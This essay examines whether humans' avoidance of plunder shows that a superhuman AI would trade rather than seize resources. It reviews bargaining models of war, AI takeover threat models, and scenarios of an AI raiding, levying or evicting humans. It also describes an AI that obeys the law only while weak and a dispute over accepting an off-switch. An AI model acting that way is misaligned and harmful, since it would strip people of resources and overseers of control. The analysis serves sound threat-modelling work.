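# What can be inferred about an unconstrained optimizer from strategies humans have never adopted

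## The argument and the words it needs

People trying to predict how a very capable AI system would behave have few direct cases to study, so they often argue from human behavior. One such argument starts from the fact that powerful people and states mostly trade with weaker ones, although they could often plunder them instead. Since the powerful know their own interests, plunder must not benefit them. On this view, an AI far more capable than humans would reach the same conclusion and trade with humans. The economist Garett Jones and Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, have each defended a version of this argument. The same reasoning applies to any strategy that humans don't use, since somebody would be using it if it worked.

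Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Powerful people and states could plunder weaker ones, and mostly they trade with them.
2. If plunder paid, powerful people and states would have adopted it. (This is the hidden premise.)
3. So plunder does not pay.
4. What does not pay for humans would not pay for a capable AI, and a capable AI does what pays.
5. So a capable AI would trade with humans.

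The argument depends on a premise that is rarely stated, and without it the fact that people trade implies nothing about plunder. The opening observation, that the strong mostly trade, is also disputable. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) begins with Viking raids, feudal tribute and governments that take from their subjects. But even granting that the strong now mostly trade, the problem is what people conclude from it.

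A similar argument appears in the debate about human enhancement. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) ask of any proposed biological enhancement: if it would be beneficial, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They think the question is fair and sometimes has a good answer. Evolution may have faced a different tradeoff, lacked the means to build the trait, or favored reproduction over something people value more. For example, the brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at 2% of its mass, so extra mental energy was hard to sustain when food was scarce but is easy to sustain when food is plentiful. They are warier of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep has functions that scientists understand poorly. The question "Why does nobody do this already?" also needs a specific answer when it is about human strategies, and "because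 it does not work" is one of several possible answers.

### Terms

A *strategy* is a course of action open to someone pursuing a goal. *Non-adoption* means that people who could in principle use a strategy do not, or have largely stopped. The *inefficiency inference* is the step from "humans do not do this" to "this is inefficient" (from 1 to 3 above).

A strategy is *efficient* if it serves the chooser's own goal better than the best alternative, before counting penalties or scruples. Calling a strategy efficient does not imply approval, since an efficient theft may leave everyone else much worse off. A *constraint* is anything other than poor results that keeps a chooser from using a strategy, such as conscience, law or the need for others to cooperate. A *binding constraint* is one whose removal would change what the chooser does. The *shadow price* of a binding constraint is how much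 of its own goal the chooser gives up by respecting it.

"Does not pay" has two meanings. A would-be burglar who stays home for fear of prison can truthfully say that burglary does not pay, meaning that the risk of prison outweighs the gain. To predict the behavior of an agent that cannot be imprisoned, one needs the stronger claim that burglary is inefficient, a poor choice even without penalties. The fact that humans have never adopted a strategy is decent evidence for the weaker claim, but the argument about AI needs the stronger one.

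An *unconstrained optimizer* is an imagined agent that picks whatever best serves its goal, without moral or legal restraint. Physics, cost, ignorance and rivals still limit it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists what would limit even an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories, and more intelligence would not supply it. Chaotic systems are hard to predict, and nothing travels faster than light. The list has a separate entry for "constraints from humans", such as laws and the wish not to harm people, and this is the only entry that does not apply to an unconstrained optimizer. Some of the other limits may loosen with time, as the agent finds new kinds of experiment or builds better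 instruments.

Thompson shows how rivals and future payoffs can also restrain an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and that no government can punish. People who lose everything today produce less tomorrow, or they move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. Suppose a raid yields 14 now and 5 in every later period, while a steady levy yields 10 in every period. By Thompson's formula, the AI does at least as well with the levy if it values a payoff in the next period at four-ninths or more of the same payoff today. Thompson still classes the levy as a kind of theft rather than trade, since humans get nothing in return. An agent can therefore hold back from plunder out of self-interest without doing what the everyday argument predicts.

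### Why people leave a strategy alone

Humans may never have adopted a strategy because it is inefficient. There are at least six other possible explanations, and they have different implications for an agent without moral or legal restraint.

| Explanation | What it means | Would an unconstrained optimizer choose differently? |
|---|---|---|
| It does not pay | An alternative serves the goal better, even before penalties or scruples | No, if its situation is the same |
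| Conscience | The strategy would pay, but people think it wrong | Yes |
| Law | The strategy would pay if nobody punished it | Yes |
| Coordination | The strategy would pay if others joined in or stood aside, and they do not | Only if it can do without them or bring them along |
| Not discovered | Nobody has thought of it, or nobody knows that it works | Only if it makes the discovery |
| Not feasible | People lack the means | Only if it has the means |
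| Not sought | People want something else | Only if its goal calls for it |

Conscience and law are easy to confuse because they often forbid the same acts. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), separated them by imagining a "bad man" who cares nothing for his neighbors' ethical rules but does not want to pay money or go to jail. Such a man has as much reason as a good one to avoid trouble with the courts. For him there is no real difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount, because each is a price on the act.

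People who sell something an AI needs can face a coordination problem. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) considers several identical groups of suppliers. They could get a good price if they held out together, but none of them holds out, and they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no deal.

The gene-editing technique CRISPR is a case of late discovery. Amodei recounts that biologists had known of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Anyone who applied the inefficiency inference during those years would have concluded that using it to edit genes was a bad idea.

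Trade with ants is infeasible because nobody can tell the ants what the job is or promise them sugar for doing it. People who expect a superintelligence to have no use for humans sometimes remark that humans do not trade with ants, as though ants had nothing to sell. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that they do. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or roughly $3 worth of sugar, and Grace guesses that it could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day. Human cleaners cost around $35 an hour. If those guesses are anywhere near right, people would save a lot of money by hiring ants if they could communicate with them.

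Bostrom and colleagues mention a strategy that nobody has sought: turning a new BMW into a crude device for collecting rain. A mediocre technician could do it, but drivers want a car.

### The same behavior with and without a binding constraint

Suppose that trade yields 10 units of whatever the chooser wants. Seizure yields 14, after subtracting the effort and the fighting, but it brings a penalty of 6, which leaves 8. The chooser trades. Remove the penalty and the comparison is 14 against 10, so the chooser seizes. Seizure was efficient all along. The penalty was a binding constraint, and its shadow price was 4, the gap between 14 and 10. (Economists usually apply the term to a slight loosening of a constraint. For a choice between two options, the figure that matters is the gain from dropping the constraint altogether.)

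Suppose seizure instead yields only 7, perhaps because the victims hide their goods. It is then worth 1 with the penalty and 7 without it. Trade is worth 10, so the chooser trades in both cases. The law still forbids seizure, but the constraint is not binding and its shadow price is zero.

Both choosers trade year after year, and both may have excellent reputations. An observer who sees only the trading cannot tell which of them would turn to seizure if the penalty went away, and would need further evidence to assign them different probabilities of doing so.

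The first chooser switches to seizure once the penalty falls below 4. If the 6 stands for a fine of 12 and an even chance of being caught, then under the same statute a chooser who is caught only one time in four faces an expected penalty of 3, and seizure is worth 11. Thompson adds another way for a penalty to fail. In the simplest version of the model, an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips decides whether to buy it from humans or steal it, and humans then decide whether to punish. They punish only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft. An AI that foresees no punishment will steal, whatever penalty the law sets.

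Restraints can also overlap. Suppose the first chooser has a scruple that lowers the value of seizure by 5, on top of the penalty of 6, so that seizure is worth 3. Removing only the penalty raises that to 9, and removing only the scruple raises it to 8. The chooser still trades in both cases, so neither constraint is binding on its own. With both removed, seizure is worth 14 and the chooser seizes. Someone who tested the restraints one at a time would see no change in behavior and might wrongly conclude that seizure is worth less than trade even without them.

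Defenders of the everyday argument sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human spends 10,000 joules on either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI spends 5 joules on a hamburger and 20 on a video. If the human makes one video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the human saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. Both gain compared with having no dealings, which in the numbers above means 10 against nothing. The principle does not settle whether trade beats seizure, which is a separate comparison of 10 against 14 or 10 against 7. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The arithmetic depends on the other party's labor continuing to exist, and owners sent horses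 to the glue factory when the animals' work was worth less than their hay.

### Mistakes in both directions

This matters to anyone writing a *threat model*, an explicit account of who might cause harm, with what aims and abilities, and along what general path. An analyst who infers that a strategy must be inefficient because humans avoid it will leave out every such strategy, including those that an agent without human restraints would use.

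A 7 can also change over time. *AGI & War*, a short reply to Jones, argues that conquest is unprofitable today because most of the value in an economy comes from people, who are hard to steal. Once AI does the work cheaply, people will live off their property, which is easy to steal. In Mohseni's more exact version of this worry, an AI that does not care about humans will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need for that. Leverage has two parts: the fraction of the AI's output that depends on human cooperation, and the fraction that humans could destroy if bargaining failed. If humans need 10% of resources, 8% from cooperation and 4% from the threat of destruction can be enough. If the AI learns to do without most human help and the 8% shrinks to 3%, no such deal remains, however long the peaceful trade has lasted.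 Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that leverage shrinks as AI grows more capable. But a threat model that had dropped plunder because of the human record would give its users no reason to check whether leverage is shrinking.

The opposite mistake is to treat every case as a 14, as if only scruples and police kept humans from using many profitable but harmful strategies. Many strategies stay unused because they work poorly. Grace points out that force would get humans almost nothing of what ants could offer, only dead ants, some dirt and a few crumbs, because trade creates value that does not exist beforehand to be stolen. A threat model that always attributes disuse to restraint will include many strategies that never worked for anyone and would not work for an AI in the same position. Missing a real danger is probably the worse error in any single case, but testers and monitors have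 limited hours, and guarding against the 7s leaves them less time for the 14s.

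## The view that what humans avoid does not pay

Premise 2 of the everyday argument is that powerful people and states would have adopted plunder if it benefited them. Many of its defenders rely on competition, so they don't have to assume that every ruler and company has calculated correctly. They argue that whoever stumbles on a better strategy prospers, rivals copy it or go under, and after enough time the strategies still in use are the ones that benefit their users.

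### Selection without calculation

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) accepted that businesspeople cannot work out how to maximize profits, because they cannot foresee the results of their actions, but he argued that predictable patterns appear anyway. Suppose thousands of travelers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road. An economist who knows where the gasoline is can predict the traffic without assuming that any driver knew. In the same way, profitable firms survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, while unprofitable ones disappear. Imitation speeds this up, since managers copy what successful firms have in common, such as a customary markup, often without knowing why it works.

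Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave as if they were maximizing their returns, because those that do otherwise tend to lose the resources they need to continue. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which grow densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had looked for the best spot. The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz applied the idea to states. As *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) summarizes his account, states that follow "accepted and successful practices" tend to rise, while others "fall by the wayside". States often act unwisely, and they suffer for it. If robbing weaker neighbors made a state rich, the robbers should have outgrown everyone else by now and found many imitators. The military historian Bret Devereaux similarly argues that chemical weapons declined because armies gave up a weapon that did little for them.

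The argument is strongest for ordinary business practices, which thousands of firms have tried under similar conditions. But Alchian saw limits to what it proves. Selection works only on what people actually try, and survivors only have to beat their actual rivals, who may all be doing badly. Trial and error may also stall. Alchian compares it to a nearsighted grasshopper that can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the pile, because it would first have to go down. And a firm that has lasted a century may have excellent practices, or it may have been lucky. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stopped only when the loser of the first toss had drawn level, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

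*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews more exceptions that later economists found. If prices stay fixed and all firms have the same technology, firms that maximize profits grow fastest and come to dominate. But growing firms change prices, which can change the ranking of strategies, so inefficient firms sometimes drive out efficient ones. A firm that maximizes its expected payments to its owners also keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. The best strategy for surviving can therefore differ from the best one for making money, even in a competitive market.

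A more basic problem for the argument about AI is that competition tests strategies after penalties. A company that goes bankrupt paying fines for otherwise profitable thefts disappears just as surely as one whose thefts never covered their costs. In the numbers used earlier, seizure yields 14 before the penalty and 8 after it. Traders earn 10, so after a while only traders remain, and an observer may conclude that seizure is a bad business. That is true only in the burglar's sense of "does not pay", which counts the penalty, whereas the argument about AI needs seizure to yield less than trade even without the penalty.

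States are closer to the right test because no higher authority enforces a law against conquest. Waltz's theory starts from that fact. But selection among states has had few trials, since there have been far fewer great powers than grocery stores and each war takes place under different conditions. Even without a higher authority, rivals can penalize a conqueror by joining forces against it.

### Why there is usually a better deal than war

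A second argument is that fighting destroys things, so two sides about to fight could both do better by agreeing in advance on what the war would settle. This argument does not depend on a long process of elimination. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave it its standard form.

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 that they can divide. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whoever wins, fighting also causes losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, in the same units as the prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *a*, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than *p* + *b*. Because the losses from fighting are above zero for both sides, *p* + *b* is always higher than *p* − *a*, and any settlement that gives A a share between these two amounts is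 better for both sides than war.

Suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war with B over a prize worth 1, and the war would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. Fighting is then worth 0.7 to A and 0.1 to B, and the other 0.2 is lost. Both sides do better with any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9.

The result needs three assumptions, all of which Fearon considers mild. Both sides must know that there is a true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side can enjoy gambling for its own sake. The prize must also be divisible, which is less restrictive than it sounds because the parties can pay each other, bring in other issues or draw lots. Mafia families have reportedly avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

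Fearon calls war inefficient because both sides together end up with less than they could have had. Inefficiency as defined earlier depends only on the chooser's own goal. The two definitions agree as long as a good settlement is on offer. But suppose A holds only half of the prize and fighting is worth 0.7 to A. A would then rather attack than leave things as they are, and B can keep the peace only by giving up at least another 0.2. So the model predicts that the strong will seldom need to fight, but not that they will leave the weak alone.

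The opening premise is that the strong mostly trade. Fearon cites the United States' purchase of the Louisiana territory from France as an example of states settling matters with money. But military threats in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon more eager to sell, so the purchase is not clear evidence that states prefer trade to force.

In this model, peace beats war under almost any imbalance of power, but the weaker side's share shrinks to nearly nothing as the imbalance grows. If A's chance of winning is 0.99 and its cost of war is only 0.001, fighting is worth 0.989 to A, so A would accept 0.99 without a fight. B can hold out for at most 0.011 of the prize, since A would rather fight than leave it more. B may get even less, because fighting is worth only 0.01 minus B's own costs to B. If war would cost B more than 0.01, B would rather surrender everything than fight.

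Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake, so a cost of 0.001 could be realistic. Wrecked cities and factories are a large loss in a quarrel over one province, but a decade of rebuilding might be negligible to an AI that plans to use the Earth's resources for thousands of years.

### Barnett's lawful AIs

Matthew Barnett applies an argument from the economics of war to AI. He thinks people who fear a takeover should ask whether it would serve the AI's goal better than working within the law, whereas they tend to ask whether an AI could carry one out. The definition of an efficient strategy requires the same comparison between a takeover and working within the law.

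Barnett thinks a takeover usually would not be worthwhile for an AI. It can fail, and each additional ally could expose the plan. An AI that wants paperclips could instead take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. If its skills are extraordinary, its wages will be too. Barnett argues that human weakness, often cited as a reason for alarm, also reduces the motive for attack, just as Jeff Bezos gains nothing by treating a minimum-wage worker as a threat. AIs might grow much richer than humans without spending resources on overthrowing anyone.

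One argument for this view is that AIs that own property will want rules that protect it from other AIs. Newer models will outclass them, so they also have a reason not to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete. Barnett compares this with a government seizing the wealth of everyone over 80, which would make younger people worry about losing their own wealth later.

Barnett also doubts that one AI, or a united group of AIs, will ever be strong enough to ignore everyone else. Wealth, company revenue and national power are all very unequally distributed, but a single holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. Barnett has put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within the next 50 years at perhaps 10%, and higher over the very long run.

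Only part of this argument applies to an unconstrained optimizer. The waste of war and the chance of defeat result from the strategy itself, so an AI without scruples would still have to count them. But Barnett also lists legal punishment after a failed coup and loss of standing with other AIs that dislike thieves, which are penalties that others impose. If breaking the law would be worthwhile without these penalties, lawful behavior lasts only as long as someone can impose them. An AI that follows Barnett's reasoning would obey the law while it is weak and check from time to time whether it still needs to.

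The property argument has a gap as well. A rule of "never rob an AI" would protect the AIs' own holdings about as well as "never rob anyone", but it wouldn't protect human property. Barnett can answer that once AIs have excluded humans, they could exclude older AIs next, so older AIs will oppose the narrower rule. That answer is fair if the AIs see humans as merely the oldest generation in a series, but weaker if they see an obvious difference between humans and themselves. The example of people over 80 doesn't settle this, because they can vote and many have children who love them, so their safety may have little to do with younger people's self-interest.

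Barnett objects to calling a future catastrophic merely because AIs own 99.99% of it. The remaining 0.01% of a universe-sized economy could make every human many times richer than today. But when the two sides are very unequal, the bargaining model puts an upper limit on the human share, and the only lower limit is what humans could get by fighting, which may be less than 0.01%.

### Why the deal may be out of reach

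The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same bargaining model in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* but is much less reassured. The paper is about AIs that are roughly as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. To reach a deal, the two sides must roughly agree on who would win a war, and each must be able to trust the other to keep its word. Goldstein expects both conditions to be hard to meet.

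In the earlier case, war costs each side 0.1. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 while humans put it at 0.5, the AI will not accept less than 0.7. Humans expect 0.4 from fighting, so they will not concede more than 0.6, and no split satisfies both. In general, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' estimate by more than the combined costs of war, here 0.2.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AIs to differ in their estimates of who would win a war between them. Scores on AI tests do not translate into chances of victory. No such war has happened before, and it might be fought over data and networks instead of territory. Even developers cannot read a trained system's plans from its inner workings. All this makes the outcome hard to predict. That alone need not cause disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure, but AIs may analyze evidence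 differently from humans, and people who think of AIs as tools may assume humans would win.

The two sides may not be able to settle their disagreement by sharing information, for reasons Fearon gave in his work on states. Two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so a lasting disagreement means that at least one of them knows something the other does not. Sharing it would help to avoid war, but each side gets a better deal if the other overrates its strength. Each therefore has a motive to bluff, and neither can easily tell the other's honest statements from bluffs. Goldstein adds that bluffing works especially well when nobody has a reliable measure of what AIs can do.

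Trust is the harder problem, because it can fail even when both sides know everything. Goldstein considers two periods, with the AI growing stronger between them. In an invented example of how this can lead to war, each period brings resources worth 1, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and whoever wins a war in the first period keeps all the resources from both periods. Humans would win a war in the first period with a probability of 0.7, but in the second with a probability of only 0.1.

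Humans can expect 1.3 from attacking at once, which is 0.7 of the total of 2, minus the 0.1 they lose by fighting. To prevent the attack, the AI can offer them everything in the first period, which is worth 1. But by the second period the AI could expect 0.8 from fighting, so humans cannot count on keeping more than 0.2. The most they can expect from peace is 1.2, so they attack. Both sides would do better with a division of 1.4 for humans and 0.6 for the AI, since the AI can expect only 0.5 from fighting in the first period. But this division would require the AI to give humans 0.4 in the second period, when it would no longer have any reason to give them that much.

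In this case, the side that is growing weaker starts the war, and the AI may foresee that and strike first. Negotiating over some things makes matters worse, because a concession shifts the balance of power. An AI that agrees to an off-switch has less to bargain with later, as do humans who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, high ground that gives its holder an advantage in any later fighting.

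Human enemies can sometimes keep a war limited because both sides have cities and civilians, and each spares the other's in the hope of protecting its own. An AI may have no civilians to protect, and its data centers may be inside human cities.

A reliable agreement can still be more rewarding than plunder, but it may not be available, and a strategy is efficient only relative to the best available alternative. Someone who prefers a trade worth 10 to a seizure worth 7 would choose seizure if nobody could guarantee the trade. The human record of restraint comes from parties who have had time to learn about each other and whose strength usually changes slowly. How far that record applies to AI depends a good deal on how quickly power shifts. Goldstein grants that rational parties may be able to bargain through gradual shifts in power and considers sudden jumps the most dangerous. Barnett expects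 AIs to gain power gradually, which would leave more room for compromise.

Goldstein does not apply the bargaining model to AIs that are vastly stronger than humanity. People who step on anthills are not at war with the ants in the model's sense, because they lose almost nothing in the conflict.

### Garett Jones and the price of labor

In his version of the everyday argument, Garett Jones points to today's inequalities of power. If a large gap in power were enough to produce plunder, we should see much more of it. This adds real-world evidence, which neither the selection argument nor the bargaining model provides on its own.

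*AGI & War* replies to Jones that people are harder to steal than property, and uses the United States and Mexico as an example. Even if the United States could easily defeat Mexico, it would ruin much of what Mexicans produce and lose a trading partner.

Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 80 from people's work and 20 from land, mines and machines. A conqueror can take all of the 20 but only a quarter of the 80, and occupation costs 15 a year, so conquest nets 25. If trade with the country is worth 30, trade is better. Now suppose AI does most of the work so cheaply that wages collapse, and 80 of the 100 comes from property and 20 from people's work. The same conquest nets 70. The conqueror also doesn't have to give up the benefits of trade, because it can put its own AIs to work in the conquered territory.

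This reply accepts Jones's observation but draws a narrower conclusion from it. Trade between unequal parties today shows that robbing people is a poor choice when the people are the main asset, but it is little evidence about other cases. The reply does overstate how easy property is to steal. A mine cannot run away or go on strike, but a weaker country may have its own AIs to defend it, and some weaker countries have nuclear weapons. Cheap labor makes property more valuable to a thief without necessarily making the theft less difficult or risky.

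### Thompson's four situations

Thompson's model of an AI that wants humans' zinc is the most systematic defense of the view that even a hostile AI would limit what it takes. Thompson puts humans in four situations, removing one protection after another.

In the first case, governments can punish the AI with fines, caps on its electricity or computing power, or the loss of a deposit. The AI trades if it expects governments to use these powers.

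In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. If it takes everything, people move away with as much of their productive capacity as they can and never return. It can avoid this by "skimming", or taking only as much as people will put up with. It never trades, because skimming always yields more. Competition between the AI and its rivals protects people, but leaves them worse off than they would be under a government that can enforce its laws.

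In the third situation, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. It faces the choice described earlier between a raid and a steady levy, and it prefers the levy if it cares enough about later periods. Thompson expects AIs to be patient enough because they have no natural lifespan. Such an AI might also commit to a fixed tax to give humans a reason to produce more.

Trade is possible even in the last situation, which looks the bleakest because the AI has a single opportunity to take from humans and no stake in their future. Humans move first, and they can choose to produce only what they need to survive. An AI that wants more zinc than that has to pay in advance, because it cannot steal zinc that humans have not produced. Suppose the trade is worth 10 to the AI if the zinc arrives immediately, and leaving humans alone to pursue other business is worth 6. The AI will pay in advance if it values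 a later delivery at 60% or more of an immediate one. Humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would take the little they have. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Thompson's description of human welfare as getting worse at each step is not quite right if the payoffs are comparable across the four versions. In the fourth version, humans who are paid in advance get their best outcome, the same as under effective government. They do much better than under the levy in the third version because they can withhold their work. An AI that could force people to work would remove that option. Thompson treats enslavement as a variant of the third version, in which the owner provides food, education and health care to the extent that they raise output.

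According to Thompson, the worst outcome requires three conditions at the same time:

1. Humans cannot impose credible sanctions.
2. They have nowhere to go.
3. The AI cares little about the future.

The outcome requires all three conditions to hold, which is more likely than it looks because they are not independent. An AI strong enough to resist every government is also more likely to have no rivals to whom people could flee. An AI can also be impatient despite having no natural lifespan. If it expects its developer to replace it with a newer model within a year, it has few later periods to care about.

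The model also depends on human work remaining valuable, so the reply to Jones applies here too. In the earlier example, a raid brought the AI 14 at once but left it with 5 instead of 10 in each later period, because humans produced less. If the AI can run the mines itself and earn 9 in each period after a raid, the levy is better only when the AI values the next period at more than four-fifths of the present, instead of four-ninths. If it can earn 10 or more, the raid is better however patient the AI is. Above 10, a patient AI gains more from the raid than an impatient one, because it puts more weight on the years in which it will own the mines.

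The same change undermines the other protections against an AI that is too strong to punish. People who flee cannot take the ore with them, and a threat to stop working means little to an AI that does not need the work. Sanctions are the only protection that does not depend on the value of human labor.

Thompson has two answers. The first is that an AI might leave zinc to humans because of comparative advantage, as it has better uses for its own time. The second concerns an AI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, but its work might harm them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. They would still have to own something the AI wants and could not get more easily by taking it, and they would have little to offer a self-sufficient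 AI.

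## The view that conscience, law and coordination hold humans back

Fearon's settlements and Thompson's trade in zinc both depend on the gains from making a deal. Jack Hirshleifer argues in *The Dark Side of the Force* that economists have studied deals so thoroughly that they have almost forgotten that people can also make a living by taking what others have produced, rather than by producing and exchanging things themselves. The index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, a founding text of the mainstream tradition, has no entries for "crime", "war" or "politics".

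Hirshleifer contrasts two "theorems". Coase's theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is that people never pass up a chance to cooperate through mutually beneficial exchange. Machiavelli's theorem is that nobody passes up a chance to gain at someone else's expense. Both are exaggerations, but if the second is partly true, we need to explain why the strong so often leave the weak alone. Taking from the weak may not be worthwhile. It might also benefit the strong greatly, and they may hold back because they think it wrong, fear punishment or cannot get enough others to go along.

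### Worth trading with and worth robbing

Comparative advantage makes trade better than not dealing at all, as in the swap of hamburgers for a cat video, but it does not make trade better than taking. The stronger party can gain much more by taking than by trading when the weaker party holds something that the stronger one could use far more productively.

Suppose a person lives on a plot and produces 5 units of something that a stronger party wants. The stronger party pays with goods that cost it 2, so trade brings it 3. Ignoring the person would bring it nothing, so it prefers to trade, as comparative advantage predicts. But the stronger party could produce 50 units on the same plot. If evicting the person and working the land costs 10, taking the plot brings it 40, which is 37 more than trade.

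In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that Europeans in the Americas could gain by trading with Native Americans, but that Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

A superintelligence might want all of the Sun's light, including the less than a billionth that reaches Earth. Some people conclude that it would spare us such a tiny share. Yudkowsky compares this with expecting Bernard Arnault, who has about $170 billion, to hand over $77 because it is the same fraction of his wealth. Arnault might pay $77 for something he wanted if nobody else sold it for less. By the same logic, humans could trade for their sunlight only if they produced more of what the superintelligence wants than it could produce using that light. Yudkowsky allows that even a slight fondness for people might be reason enough for it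 to give up so little light, but then the fondness would protect humans and trade would have little to do with it.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces the problem to an assumption in the economist David Ricardo's original model of trade between two countries, that either country can refuse to trade and live on its own. Because each can turn down a bad deal, neither ends up worse off than it would be without trade. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, the dictator would still want each country to make whatever it makes most efficiently, but whether the Portuguese gained would depend on the dictator's wishes. Horses could not refuse either, and the weaker party benefits reliably only when it can refuse and keep what it has.

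### Conscience

Moral feeling can protect people who could not protect themselves, but it can also stop exchanges that everyone involved wants. Alvin Roth, an economist who helps design markets, repeatedly encountered distaste for certain transactions in his work. In *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007), he describes this distaste as "every bit as real as the constraints imposed by technology". Hild and Schmidhäuser quote a later definition by Leider and Roth, in which a transaction is repugnant if the participants are willing but third parties disapprove and want to prevent it.

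People are therefore often held back by somebody else's conscience. A Californian with no scruples about eating horsemeat still cannot order it in a restaurant, because the state's voters banned its sale for human consumption in 1998, by 60% to 40%. The ban was not about food safety, and it did not protect horses from slaughter for other purposes. Selling their meat as pet food apparently remained legal.

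Roth's simplest case is dwarf tossing, in which customers, often in bars, pay to throw a small person. After French towns banned it, a performer who had made a living from it went to court. He won at first, lost on appeal in 1995 and complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". The committee sided with France. Dwarf tossing had made money for both the performer and the company that employed him, and it ended because other people disapproved, so its later absence from those towns was not evidence that it was unprofitable.

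In a smaller case, a moral objection prevented trades that would have benefited both sides. When Roth and colleagues helped Boston assign children to public schools, one of their proposals would have let two students trade places if each had priority at the school the other preferred. The city rejected it because some children had priority only so that they could join an older sibling, and people felt that families should not trade that priority away. Similar feelings explain why Americans are allowed to donate a kidney but not to sell one.

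Moral attitudes also change, which gives some evidence of what they had prevented. Many societies once condemned lending money at interest, which is now ordinary business almost everywhere outside Islamic banking. This suggests that many of the people who refrained would have profited from it. The evidence is imperfect, since a growing need for credit may have helped to change attitudes. Mercenaries, by contrast, were once an accepted part of war and are now marginal. Roth notes that an international treaty denies them the right to be treated as prisoners of war, and thinks repugnance was one cause of their decline but not the only one. Armies may also have found better ways to recruit.

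The treatment of farm animals can depend heavily on the conscience of third parties. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses hens to examine the common hope that an AI would look after humans because they produce something it values, such as truth or art. Farmers keep hens because nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs, but the cheapest way to get the most eggs was to keep the hens in miserable conditions. Breeders also changed the birds, and some modern chickens grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Hens got better treatment only where people with some power cared about them for their own sake and put pressure on the farms.

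The comparison with farm animals counts only against the claim that being useful is enough to secure good treatment. Unlike the humans in Thompson's model, who can refuse to produce a surplus, hens cannot strike or negotiate. The comparison therefore applies most directly to people who have lost that option. A useful creature may also stop being useful. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, farmers will keep far fewer cows.

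### Law

Taking the plot was worth 40 to the stronger party and trading was worth 3, so if those were its only choices, the expected penalty for taking would have to exceed 37 to protect the person. A much smaller penalty can prevent the theft if the stronger party can also buy the plot. Say the expected penalty is 15, so that taking the plot leaves the stronger party with 25. If the person will sell for 12, buying leaves it with 28, so it buys. The person could ask for almost 15 but no more, because at any higher price the stronger party would do better by taking the plot. The penalty therefore influences the price even if no theft ever happens. If the penalty falls to 4, the person can get at most 4 for the plot, which may not be enough to live on elsewhere. Hirshleifer writes that every settlement, and even exchange itself, takes place in the shadow of a potential conflict.

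If the law exists to stop people from doing what would benefit them, its prohibitions might serve as a list of strategies that benefit those who use them. The anthropologist James Frazer made a similar argument, which Sigmund Freud quotes with approval in *Totem and Taboo*. No law commands people to eat or forbids them to put their hands in the fire, because instinct already makes them eat and keeps their hands out of the fire. If nobody wanted to commit an act, lawmakers would have no reason to forbid it. Frazer concludes that we may assume the law forbids "crimes which many men have a natural propensity to commit".

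The horsemeat ban supports part of this. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Roth observed that supporters considered the ban necessary because there was demand for horsemeat. But most people who voted for it were probably disgusted by the idea of others eating horses, rather than trying to control their own appetites. Such a ban shows that somebody wants the forbidden thing, or that voters believe somebody does, but not that many people do. For example, Ontario's legislators drafted a ban on dwarf tossing in 2003, though probably only a small share of the province wanted to take part in it.

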